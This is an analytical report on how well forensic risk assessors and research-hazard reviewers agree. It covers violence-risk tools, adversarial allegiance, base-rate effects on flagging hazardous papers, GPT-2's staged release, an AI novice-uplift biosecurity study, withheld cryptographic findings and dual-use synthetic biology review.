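With structured professional judgment tools, researchers can measure agreement on the sum of the item scores and on the evaluator's final rating. Agreement on the sum should be higher, because if an evaluator is a little harsh on one item and a little lenient on another, the errors partly cancel when the scores are added. The final rating is a single judgment, so its errors can't cancel in this way.

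Research on the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA), a 20-item tool for assessing the risk of violence against partners, largely supports this. *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* (Allard, Higgs and Slight, 2024) reviewed 28 publications. Excluding one study with very low agreement, it reported ICCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for item totals and 0.40 to 0.84 for final ratings.

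In *Taking “the boss” into the real world*, De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues (2021) found the reverse at a secure youth care facility in the Netherlands. Clinicians there used the START:AV, a risk assessment tool for adolescents, in their normal work. They rated each item twice, as a strength and as a vulnerability, and then judged the risk of eight outcomes, including violence, suicide and unauthorized absence. Research assistants later rated 100 of the same cases from the files. Agreement on the total scores was much lower than in two earlier research studies, but agreement on most of the final risk ratings was not.

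| Tool and study | ICC for item totals | ICC for final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SARA, developers' study (1997) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| SARA, later study | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| SARA, third version | 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| START:AV, developers' research study | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| START:AV, Lithuanian research study | 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.49 to 0.89 |
| START:AV, Dutch routine practice | 0.42 and 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.84 |

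If anything, the method favored the Dutch totals over the final ratings. De Beuf and colleagues measured agreement on totals with a version of the ICC that ignores one evaluator being consistently stricter than another, but they counted such differences as disagreement for the final ratings. One evaluator chose "low" and the other "high" in only 21 of 786 pairs of final ratings, or about 3%.

A likely reason is that both groups based their final ratings on the young person's past. De Beuf, de Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, followed 106 young people at the same facility. For seven of the eight outcomes, the final rating correlated strongly with whether the person had a history of that behavior. The exception was unauthorized absence, which 97% had a history of, so that history could hardly distinguish one person from another. This outcome also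 had the lowest agreement in the larger reliability study, at 0.39.

Studies of other tools give mixed results on whether discretion reduces agreement. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, a pilot study of a short checklist called V-RISK-Y, reported an ICC of 0.51 for the total and 0.42 for the final rating. But in *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, staff at several kinds of institution rated written cases and agreed better on the final rating than on the total. Discretion seems to reduce agreement least when evaluators can base the final rating on a clear fact that they all have, such as a record of earlier violence. Reviewers of a new AI method usually have no comparable record.

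### The effect of being hired by one side

Each side in a Texas commitment case can hire an expert. Ismail and Looman describe a study there in which opposing experts had scored 23 sexual offenders on the PCL-R. The ICC was 0.39, less than half the manual's figure. The researchers suspected adversarial allegiance, a tendency for experts' ratings to favour the side that hired them.

Court records cannot prove that being hired changes an expert's judgment, because lawyers might choose experts who already tend to give high or low scores and would have given the same scores whoever hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explained in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only a true experiment could separate this selection from a change in judgment after hiring.

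Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran one and published it in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* It had five steps:

1. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files.
2. They randomly assigned each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defense had hired them.
3. Each expert met for 15 minutes with someone posing as a lawyer for that side. The supposed prosecutors described the offenders as a select group who were more likely than others to reoffend. The supposed defense lawyers stressed that not every sexual offender poses a high risk.
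4. All the experts received the same four files and scored each offender on two well-known risk instruments.
5. The researchers compared the scores from the two groups.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. The largest effect was d = 0.85, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

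Other effects in the experiment were smaller, and a difference in averages does not show that every expert was biased. But because the experts were assigned at random, lawyers' choice of experts cannot explain the difference. Ismail and Looman note that experts in real cases spend far more than 15 minutes with the lawyers who hire them, so the pressure on them may be greater.

Experts are poor at noticing this bias in themselves. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that many participants knew about allegiance in general but had a "blind spot" about their own. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the blind spot persisted even after the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with everyone else's. So asking reviewers to declare whether they feel biased is unlikely to be enough. A safety researcher who reviews an employer's new model has a much longer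 relationship with the interested party than these experts had.

### Disagreement without opposing sides

Some evaluators also consistently give higher scores than others. In a 2008 study that Ismail and Looman describe, Boccaccini and colleagues examined PCL-R scores for 321 Texas offenders, all of whom had been referred to the office that seeks commitment. Differences among assessors accounted for at least 30% of the variation in scores. The assessors had not all seen the same offenders, so this is weaker evidence than the allegiance experiment.

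Another Texas study, by Rufino and colleagues, added scores from independent evaluators to those from the opposing sides. The researchers attributed 28% of the variation in scores to allegiance, and 34% of the differences between raters to individual scoring habits. These estimates come from only 44 offenders, but they suggest that personal habits may matter at least as much as which side hired the evaluator. Edens and colleagues also found poor agreement between experts on the same side in Canadian criminal cases.

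Hawaii's courts appoint up to three independent evaluators for each case. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini reported in The Jury Expert on 241 cases about whether a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. All three evaluators agreed in 71% of the cases involving a first evaluation. Unanimity is harder for three people than for two, so agreement between pairs was higher. With three yes-or-no opinions, any split is two against one, which means one of the three possible pairs still agrees. A given pair therefore agreed about 81% of the time (0.71 + 0.29 / 3).

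Agreement was lower when evaluators had to judge a defendant's past mental state. *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?* covers 165 Hawaii defendants whose sanity at the time of the offense was in question. The evaluators were unanimous in 55.1% of cases, and they disagreed more often when the defendant had been under the influence of drugs or alcohol. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes other Hawaii research that found a kappa of about 0.39 on this kind of question. These are legal opinions rather than risk scores, but they show that neutral experts still often disagree.

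### Agreement and correct decisions

Decisions about release show why an organizer must compare judgments case by case. *Evaluator Agreement in Placement Recommendations for Insanity Acquittees* concerns people whom courts had recently found not guilty by reason of insanity. Psychologists recommended hospital instead of release about as often as psychiatrists did, but after allowing for chance, the two groups agreed only moderately about which people should go to hospital. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would have thought the two professions applied the same standard.

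Better agreement between raters seems to go with better predictions, as classical test theory implies. De Beuf and colleagues cite Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 meta-analysis, in which the tools predicted reoffending less well in studies where raters agreed less.

At the Dutch youth facility, the final ratings with higher agreement also tended to have higher AUCs. The correlation was 0.67, but it was based on only eight pairs of figures and was not statistically significant. Health neglect had the lowest agreement in that study, with an ICC of 0.46, and the ratings predicted it hardly better than guessing (AUC 0.52). For self-injury, the ICC was 0.83 and the AUC was 0.68.

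Evaluators can also use their disagreements to improve their ratings. In de Vogel and de Ruiter's 2006 study of the HCR-20, researchers and clinicians predicted reoffending about equally well when they worked alone. The most accurate ratings came from a consensus procedure, in which people rate the case separately and then meet to agree on a joint rating. This suggests that the raters had noticed different useful information. An organizer should record the separate ratings before the meeting, since the joint rating doesn't show how much the raters agreed at first.

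### Tracing the causes of disagreement

Researchers cannot tell from most field studies why two evaluators disagreed. In the Dutch facility, the disagreements had several causes at once. The initial training workshop had taken place 17 months before the first assessments in the study. The research assistants had only the files, while the clinicians knew the young people but often lacked the time to read the daily notes. In 21 cases, the assistants recorded recent violence that the clinicians had not, and the opposite happened in only four. The manual also set no clear boundary between a moderate and a high score on an item. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers need to vary one while keeping the others as constant as possible.

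The allegiance experiment isolates the effect of the hiring side. Every expert used the same instruments on the same files and was randomly assigned to believe that one side or the other had hired them. The Hawaii panels have no opposing sides, so their remaining disagreement must have other causes, but we cannot tell which from the panels alone.

One SARA study in the review by Allard and colleagues examined how missing information affects agreement. A second rater scored cases from the first rater's notes, from a recording, or from both. With the notes alone, the ICC was 0.29 for item totals and 0.18 for final ratings. With the recording alone, it was 0.84 for item totals but only 0.28 for final ratings. Missing information thus accounted for much of the disagreement about the items, but agreement on the final ratings stayed low even when the raters had nearly the same material. Unexpectedly,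 agreement was low again when the second rater had both sources (0.36 and 0.10), so the individual figures should be read with some caution.

Two linked studies of disability claims, known as RELY, come closest to isolating the effect of training on agreement. Psychiatrists estimated how much work a claimant could still do, as a percentage. One psychiatrist interviewed the claimant, three others watched the interview on video, and all four independently filled out the same structured form. The second study used more intensive training and left less time between the training and the assessments.

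*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* compares the results of the two studies. For claimants' ability to do their last job, differences in strictness between psychiatrists accounted for 24% of the variation in the first study and 7% in the second. The share of paired estimates within 25 percentage points of each other rose from 61.6% to 73.6%. The better training probably explains some of the improvement, although the two studies used different claimants and the researchers did not formally test the training's effect.

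Even so, the psychiatrists became no better at distinguishing claimants who could work more from those who could work less. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* reports an ICC of 0.43 for the first study and 0.44 for the second. If real differences between claimants made up a little under half of the variation in both studies, then the share due to disagreement about particular claimants, together with random error, grew from about a third to about a half. All four psychiatrists saw the same interview, and none worked for an opposing side, so most of this disagreement must have come from how they interpreted what they saw.

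## Rare harms and missing feedback

Courts record violent offenses, and enough people commit them that researchers in Alberta could show that the VRAG-R overstated risk. Reviewers of AI research have much less evidence to check their judgments against. Very few papers probably contribute to serious harm, and when one does, the connection may be impossible to prove.

### What a flag means when few papers are hazardous

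Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, and 5 of them are hazardous, meaning that they would contribute to serious harm if published. Nobody knows the real number. The reviewers flag 70% of the hazardous papers (their sensitivity) and pass 70% of the harmless ones (their specificity). If ratings of both kinds of paper follow bell curves with the same spread, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, which is higher than most tools for predicting violence achieve.

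On average, the reviewers flag 3.5 of the 5 hazardous papers and 298.5 of the 995 harmless ones. Of these 302 flagged papers, about 1.2% are hazardous. The table repeats the calculation for higher base rates.

| Hazardous papers per 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers flagged | 3.5 | 35 | 175 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 298.5 | 285 | 225 |
| All flagged papers | 302 | 320 | 400 |
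| Share of flagged papers that are hazardous | 1.2% | 10.9% | 43.8% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are hazardous | 0.2% | 2.2% | 12.5% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every column. In the last column, about 44% of flagged papers are hazardous, close to the 41% of people rated "high risk" who went on to offend violently in Fazel's 2012 meta-analysis. A forensic rating of high risk is informative partly because violence is fairly common among the people courts and prisons send for assessment.

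The effect of a flag is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from these reviewers multiplies the odds that a paper is hazardous by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, whatever the base rate. If 5 in 1,000 papers are hazardous, the odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 85.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the conference does with flagged papers. If a specialist spends half an hour on each one, the conference uses about 150 hours and has a chance to catch most of the hazardous papers. If it rejects every flagged paper, it suppresses about 85 harmless papers for every hazardous one. That could still be right if the hazardous paper would have helped cause a catastrophe, but the organizers would have to believe that publishing it would do more than 85 times as much harm as suppressing a harmless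 paper.

A second review of the 302 flagged papers has limited benefit. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first, makes unrelated errors, and can clear a paper alone, about 92 papers will remain flagged. Only 2.7% of those will be hazardous, and the two rounds together will have missed half of the hazardous papers. Reviewing only papers on sensitive topics can help more. If 4 of the 5 hazardous papers are among 100 on a few such topics, reviewers who read only those 100 will flag about 32, of which 9% will be hazardous. However, they will catch 2.8 hazardous papers on average, instead of the 3.5 they would catch by reading every paper.

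Rare hazards also make it hard to measure how good the reviewers are. Even if the organizers learned which papers were hazardous, they would have only five to test sensitivity on. If the reviewers caught four, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from 28% to 99%. To collect 100 hazardous papers, the conference would need about 20,000 submissions.

### Why reviewers seldom learn whether they were right

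In practice, the organizers do not learn how hazardous every paper is. Courts also cannot observe some outcomes, because a person in detention cannot offend in the community. But they release many people with high scores, including the 27 in the top category in Alberta, and researchers can count how many reoffend. An unpublished paper provides no such evidence. If no harm follows, the reviewer may have prevented it, or publication might not have caused any.

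If the conference in the example withheld all 302 flagged papers, the 698 it published would include 1.5 hazardous ones on average. Reviewers who picked 302 papers at random would let through about 3.5. Even if every hazardous paper led to visible harm, the conference could not reliably tell from one year's results whether its reviewers were skilled or picking at random. It would also learn nothing about the roughly 298 harmless papers it had withheld. When US advisers reversed their verdict on two papers about H5N1 bird flu in 2012, they could not learn from any outcome which verdict was right.

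Publishing a paper provides only some of the missing feedback, because any harm it causes is hard to trace. A conviction identifies the offender, but investigators of a fraud or cyberattack seldom learn what the attacker had read. The attacker may also have combined a paper with forum posts, older methods and advice from a chatbot, and might have done the same harm without any one of them.

Tracing influences is hard even in an experiment. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI chatbots help novices with computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. They logged all chatbot use on their own platform, but could not rule out that some participants had used one elsewhere.

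People who want to misuse research also adapt to what reviewers do. If they cannot get one method, they can look for another, unlike a prisoner, who cannot change his criminal record before an evaluator scores it. Zhang and colleagues noted that when a chatbot openly refuses a request, a determined user may try another route. The benefit of withholding a paper is therefore the difference between the harm the paper would enable and the harm people can do with the next best method. Defenders adapt too, so a method that is dangerous today may be useless once they have fixed the flaw it exploits.

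What is already public keeps changing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and the researchers added it to the study. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. The comparison group was supposed to have only the internet, but the researchers had to tell them how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results, so an "internet-only" baseline was already somewhat artificial.

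One of their eight sets of tasks shows how much the baseline can matter. Both groups received the main published paper on the problem, and the chatbots gave no clear advantage, with an average score of 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect the paper already supplied most of the help a chatbot could give. Model refusals and an omission from the participants' instructions also affected this comparison, so the explanation is tentative. Still, a reviewer could correctly find large uplift in February and much less by autumn if someone published a good tutorial in between.

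A forensic evaluator can also compare a person with a reference population, such as the Ontario offenders used to develop the VRAG-R. Reviewers of a new AI method have no large group of similar methods with known outcomes, and it is often unclear what would count as similar. They also usually judge a paper only once, and nobody can recall a method after thousands of people have downloaded it. A parole officer, by contrast, can reassess a parolee a year later and change his supervision.

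Reviewers can still test parts of a judgment. Experiments can measure uplift, and experts can forecast nearer events and score those forecasts within months, as a partial substitute for outcomes. But success on either would not prove that the overall decision to publish or withhold was right.

### Tools for assessing violent extremists

Terrorist attacks are much rarer than ordinary violence, so tools for assessing violent extremists are the closest forensic comparison. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a 2025 systematic review by Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, screened 10,859 records for studies completed by the end of 2021 and found only 20 that qualified. Together, those studies covered six tools and 1,106 people.

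The most encouraging results were for agreement between raters, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings. Only two studies examined agreement in the field, and kappas in one of them ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. As with tools for assessing ordinary violence, good agreement among researchers did not guarantee good agreement in practice.

The evidence on accuracy was much weaker. Every study assessed people after it was already known whether they had become violent. For the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), the pooled correlation between ratings and outcomes was 0.62. If about half of the people in those studies had carried out attacks, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.87, far above the 0.7 or so typical of tools that assess the risk of ordinary violence.

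That figure is probably too high. Researchers had assembled nearly all the samples from public sources, such as news articles and biographies. After an attack, journalists search the attacker's past for warning signs, and they may find more than an assessor would have found a year earlier. The results also varied widely between studies, and the confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.35 to 0.77. Some studies measured whatever outcome was available, such as whether the authorities had stopped an attack, which depends on the police as well as the attacker.

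Even an accurate tool would produce many false alarms at such low base rates, as in the conference example. Critics of these tools also object that researchers often look for traits that attackers share without checking how common those traits are among people who never attack. A checklist for AI papers could go wrong in the same way. If every misused paper came with code, releasing code would look like a strong warning sign, even if nearly all harmless papers came with code too.

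Several scholars have concluded that assessors of extremists should use structured professional judgment (SPJ) instead of a formula, partly because there is too little evidence to build one. Five of the six tools use SPJ. The same argument applies to AI research, where nobody has the outcome data needed to set a formula's weights. But the weakness of formulas does not show that experts using discretion are accurate. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues could not recommend one tool over another. They advised against basing important security decisions on these tools alone, but considered them useful as checklists.

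Without data on outcomes, researchers can still measure how consistently assessors rate risk. A more detailed study, *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), did this for a revised version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment. The tool has 34 main indicators, some that raise the risk and some that lower it, and the assessor rates each as low, moderate or high. After two days of training, two researchers independently rated 30 people convicted of terrorist offenses in the Netherlands, using extensive court files.

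Average agreement was good to excellent, but six indicators had low reliability. The ICC was 0.95 for a history of violent crime, which assessors can check against records, and only 0.53 for planning or preparing an attack, which they would particularly want to judge correctly. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on 30 cases (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.74).

The study's design probably raised agreement somewhat. Duits and Kempes told the second rater which source the first had used, so that the two would not disagree just because they had relied on different documents. Both raters also scored an indicator as 0 if the files did not mention it. In practice, assessors must find the relevant documents themselves, and ideally they also interview the person. The study did not test whether the ratings predicted anything.

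### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a much smaller version instead. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), the company reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

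Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI some feedback that a single decision would not have. It could watch how people used one version before releasing the next, and outside researchers had time to study the risks. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model.

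This was a sensible way to estimate the uplift from one more release. But a company that always compares a model with the previous one can accept many small increases without ever assessing their total. Credibility is also only part of the hazard, since a spammer may care more about whether the model is cheap and easy to use.

The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret. The full model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since readers do not recognize a convincing fake. For most of the nine months, OpenAI was observing smaller models than the one it was worried about.

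In August, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of about the same size as the full model, so OpenAI's restriction could have kept such a model from the public for only about six months. Anyone judging the decision by what happened afterwards has only that period to examine. People have since used far more capable models for spam and propaganda, which makes the general worry look reasonable but does not show that withholding this particular model prevented any harm.

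### Publishing the novice-uplift study

Zhang and colleagues had to make a decision about a finding rather than a model. They had recruited 57 novices and compared those who could use chatbots with those who could use only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Chatbots multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with chatbots outscored experts without them.

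In the paper's impact statement, the researchers acknowledged that publishing their work could create an attention hazard, the danger of drawing notice to something already public. They published anyway because they thought concealment would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who need to respond to it and hold back work on governance, training and access controls. They reported combined results and left out operational detail that could help with misuse.

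Because the researchers wrote down their reasons, other experts can dispute a particular step, such as whether leaving out the details was enough. A checkbox on a conference form doesn't allow that. But the statement includes no estimate of how likely the paper is to attract a would-be attacker or how much it will help defenders. An outside reviewer could accept every fact in it and still reach the opposite verdict by weighing those two effects differently. The researchers also had an interest in publishing their own work.

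The experiment is good evidence about chatbots but very little evidence about whether publication was safe. To judge that, someone would have to know whether the paper led any attacker to try a chatbot, and whether it led any company or government to improve its safeguards. Improved safeguards might leave a public record, but an attacker's attempt probably would not. The experiment also measured uplift only on digital tasks, and Zhang and colleagues called it an urgent open question how the results carry over to physical laboratories.

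### Withholding the cryptographic findings

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld the methods. They told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public."

A second expert body, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), agreed. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, that it affected algorithms in current use, and that there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

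This is useful support, but it may not be an independent rating. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and did not describe how the NCSC had checked it. If the British experts relied mainly on the American briefing, any mistake in that briefing could appear in both assessments.

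The phrase "no immediate threat" is also compatible with very different responses. The NSA and two other US agencies used similar words, but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. These organizations are responsible for different systems, so their dates could differ even if they agree about the danger. Without a probability or a date for the threat, outsiders cannot tell whether they agree.

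Outside experts had little information. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or said whether the discovery merely weakened them or broke them completely. Speculation grew increasingly dire. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the mixed messages had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the experts who could have explained the threat were staying quiet (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

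Later events may not show how grave the danger was either. If everyone switches to the new standards in time, there may be no attack even if the danger was grave, and the precautions will look excessive to anyone who never believed in it. A spy agency that exploited the weaknesses would try to keep this secret. The clearest test would be another team finding and publishing the same weaknesses. This may not take long, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. The prospect of rediscovery also limits how much extra time secrecy can provide.

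A different set of findings by Anthropic, published on 30 November, allowed much more checking. They concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the newer standards. According to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had formed to advise researchers on how to disclose such advances. Anthropic gave the results to several CIRG members two weeks before publication.

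CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. It also says that it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Other cryptographers can check the first judgment against the published mathematics, and they can check the second by seeing whether the attack improves.

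CIRG also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had put into each. Public announcements mostly cover successful attacks. If laboratories recorded failed attacks too, reviewers could begin to estimate how often a serious weakness occurs and how surprising the next one should be.

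## How reviewers of dual-use biology rate the same projects

Biologists have reviewed research for possible misuse longer than AI researchers have, but they get little more feedback on their decisions. The National Academies knew of only one serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001. But biology has the closest thing to a controlled study of how much hazard reviewers agree. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had experienced reviewers and students assess the same four projects.

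### Eighteen experts, 49 students and four projects

The four projects came from past years of iGEM, a competition in which student teams from around the world spend a summer on a synthetic biology project. They dealt with insect vectors, unusual amino acids, immune escape, and psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Greene and colleagues ran a pilot survey with other experts to find projects that raised enough concern to merit review but differed from each other. None of the four involved an agent or type of experiment on the US government's lists, so US policy would not have required a formal review.

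The 18 experts came from a pool of past iGEM reviewers and specialists in assessing dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 49 students had recently taken part in iGEM. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated their familiarity with the concept of DURC at 4.29 on average, and the students rated theirs at 2.28.

For each project, reviewers read four to eight pages adapted from the team's own safety form. They then answered questions about what harms and benefits were possible, how large they would be, and how likely. The questions came largely from a 2014 US government guide for research institutions. Reviewers next rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), then considered eight measures for managing it, ranging from careful communication to stopping the project. The method resembles structured professional judgment, because the questions were fixed but reviewers used their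 own judgment to set the overall rating.

Reviewers could assess as many of the four projects as they liked, and experts assessed two on average. Each project received ratings from 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students.

### Experts varied as much as students

The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. For each, at least one expert gave a rating three points higher than another who had read the same pages and answered the same questions.

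Greene and colleagues expected experts to agree with one another more than students would, because experts could draw on a common body of knowledge. They found no sign of this, either across all the projects or on any single one, though with so few experts they could have missed a modest difference. The experts were also no more confident in their ratings than the students were.

| Average answer | Experts | Students |
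|---|---|---|
| Overall risk, all projects (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Overall risk, psilocybin project | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| Overall risk, immune escape project | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Expected benefits, all projects (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.03 |
| Measures endorsed per project, out of 8 | 2.43 | 3.61 |
| Share of synthetic biology research with DURC potential | 46% | 48% |

Experts saw less risk on average than students did and recommended fewer measures, although the differences on immune escape and on benefits could be due to chance. The largest gap, on psilocybin, may come mostly from different definitions of dual use. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, one sentence in the instructions clarifying this could remove much of the disagreement.

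The widest disagreement in the study was over the share of current synthetic biology research that could be DURC (last row of the table). Experts and students gave nearly the same average, but individual experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%, even though the survey included the official definition. The experts' answers varied significantly more than the students'. Many students answered about 50%, a natural choice for someone with no firm view, so some of their apparent agreement may just be shared uncertainty.

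Reviewers who were excited about a project, knew its topic well or expected large benefits from it did not rate its risk noticeably lower or higher than others did, so the ratings showed no sign of these kinds of bias.

Filling in the form barely changed the students' average risk ratings, which they gave right after reading about each project and again after answering the questions. Greene and colleagues had thought the questions might make students notice how much they did not know. But they compared only averages, so some students could have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs. The experts rated each project only once, and every group filled in the form, so the study can't show whether the questions brought the experts' ratings closer together or made anyone more accurate.

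### Agreement on what to do

Two randomly chosen experts who reviewed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures. They agreed 81% of the time about modifying or stopping the project and 53% of the time about the other six measures, such as extra training or closer monitoring. Agreement was lowest for the insect project (50%) and highest for the psilocybin project (70%).

Greene and colleagues did not correct these percentages for chance. A rough correction, which is not theirs, is possible from their other results. Experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight measures on average, or about 30%. If two experts had each picked measures at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58, or 58% of them. The observed 60% is barely higher, and the corresponding kappa is about 0.05:

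(0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.05

This calculation ignores differences between the measures. Experts rarely wanted to modify or stop a project. If they endorsed each of those two measures 10% of the time, they must have endorsed the other six about 37% of the time to reach an average of 2.43 measures. Random choices at these rates would give 82% agreement on the first two measures and 53% on the other six, almost exactly what Greene and colleagues observed. The 81% figure therefore mainly reflects how rarely experts endorsed drastic measures.

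This kappa is based on a few dozen expert reviews, so the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. An average over eight measures can also hide agreement on one of them. Reviewers recommended better biosecurity for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, presumably to prevent theft of the drug. They were much less likely to recommend it for the other projects. So the experts could agree when a project had an obvious problem with an obvious remedy.

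The experts agreed less about whether to stop a project, the most serious decision. Two of the eight who answered would have stopped the insect project, and one of eight would have stopped the psilocybin project. A review committee of five drawn from the same pool could easily include no one who would stop the project under review.

Reviewers who saw more risk usually recommended more measures, but the correlation was only 0.49. Differences in perceived risk account for about a quarter of the variation in the number of measures (0.49² = 0.24). Much of the rest could come from how much risk each reviewer would tolerate, or from how burdensome they thought the measures would be. Greene and colleagues suspect that experts knew more than students about the delays that extra safeguards cause.

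### Why borderline projects lower agreement

These results probably overstate how much reviewers disagree about biological research in general. iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work, such as research on pathogens that require high-containment laboratories, and Greene and colleagues chose projects that had raised some concern. The sample therefore included no obviously dangerous or obviously harmless projects.

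Borderline cases reduce agreement in two ways. First, small differences between reviewers matter more near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose all reviewers use the same threshold for flagging a project, but each one's estimate of the hazard includes independent random error. The table shows how often two of them would agree if the errors follow a bell curve.

| True hazard of the project | Chance that one reviewer flags it | Chance that two reviewers agree |
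|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation of error above it | 84% | 73% |
| Two standard deviations above it | 98% | 96% |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row. They almost always agree on a clearly dangerous project, but on one exactly at the threshold they agree only as often as they would by tossing coins.

The second way affects the ICC, which falls when cases are alike, as it did for the high scorers in the Canadian study of the Psychopathy Checklist. Suppose that disagreement between reviewers adds a variance of 1 to ratings on a five-point scale. If the projects are all borderline, their true ratings might have a variance of only 0.25, so the ICC is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Adding some plainly safe and plainly dangerous projects might raise the variance of the true ratings to 2. The ICC would then be 2 / 3, or about 0.67, though the reviewers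 are no better. In the Greene study, the average ratings of three of the four projects were statistically indistinguishable, which left very little real difference for reviewers to agree on.

The same reviewers can therefore produce a low figure on borderline cases and a high figure on a broad sample. The broad figure shows how well reviewers can sort many submissions. The borderline figure matters more for a committee, because obviously harmless projects don't need a committee's approval. Greene and colleagues recommend adding clearly low-risk and high-risk projects to future studies as benchmarks, which would let researchers report both figures.

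Students rated the same borderline projects, so the choice of projects cannot explain why the experts agreed with one another no better than the students did. It also does not explain why experts' estimates for the whole field ranged from 3% to 100%.

Greene and colleagues name other limits. Their reviewers worked alone, while real committees discuss projects and can pool what they know. The reviewers also could not question the researchers running the projects, and several complained that they had too little information to judge some projects. Both limits probably increased disagreement. The study may also have understated disagreement, because it counted "seriously consider" and "the team should not continue without this strategy" as the same answer, though a team would treat them very differently.

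### Disagreement about the threat itself

A reviewer who estimates how likely someone is to misuse a result needs some view of who might attack and how often. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that analyzing the security risks of biological research requires first judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how far legitimate research is at risk of misuse.

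Fifty-nine experts answered such questions in a Delphi study, in which panelists make separate estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. The National Academies later cited the study to support their statement that experts have "fundamentally divergent views about the nature of the biosecurity threat." Reviewers who start from very different beliefs about attackers can agree on every technical detail of a paper and still rate its risk differently.

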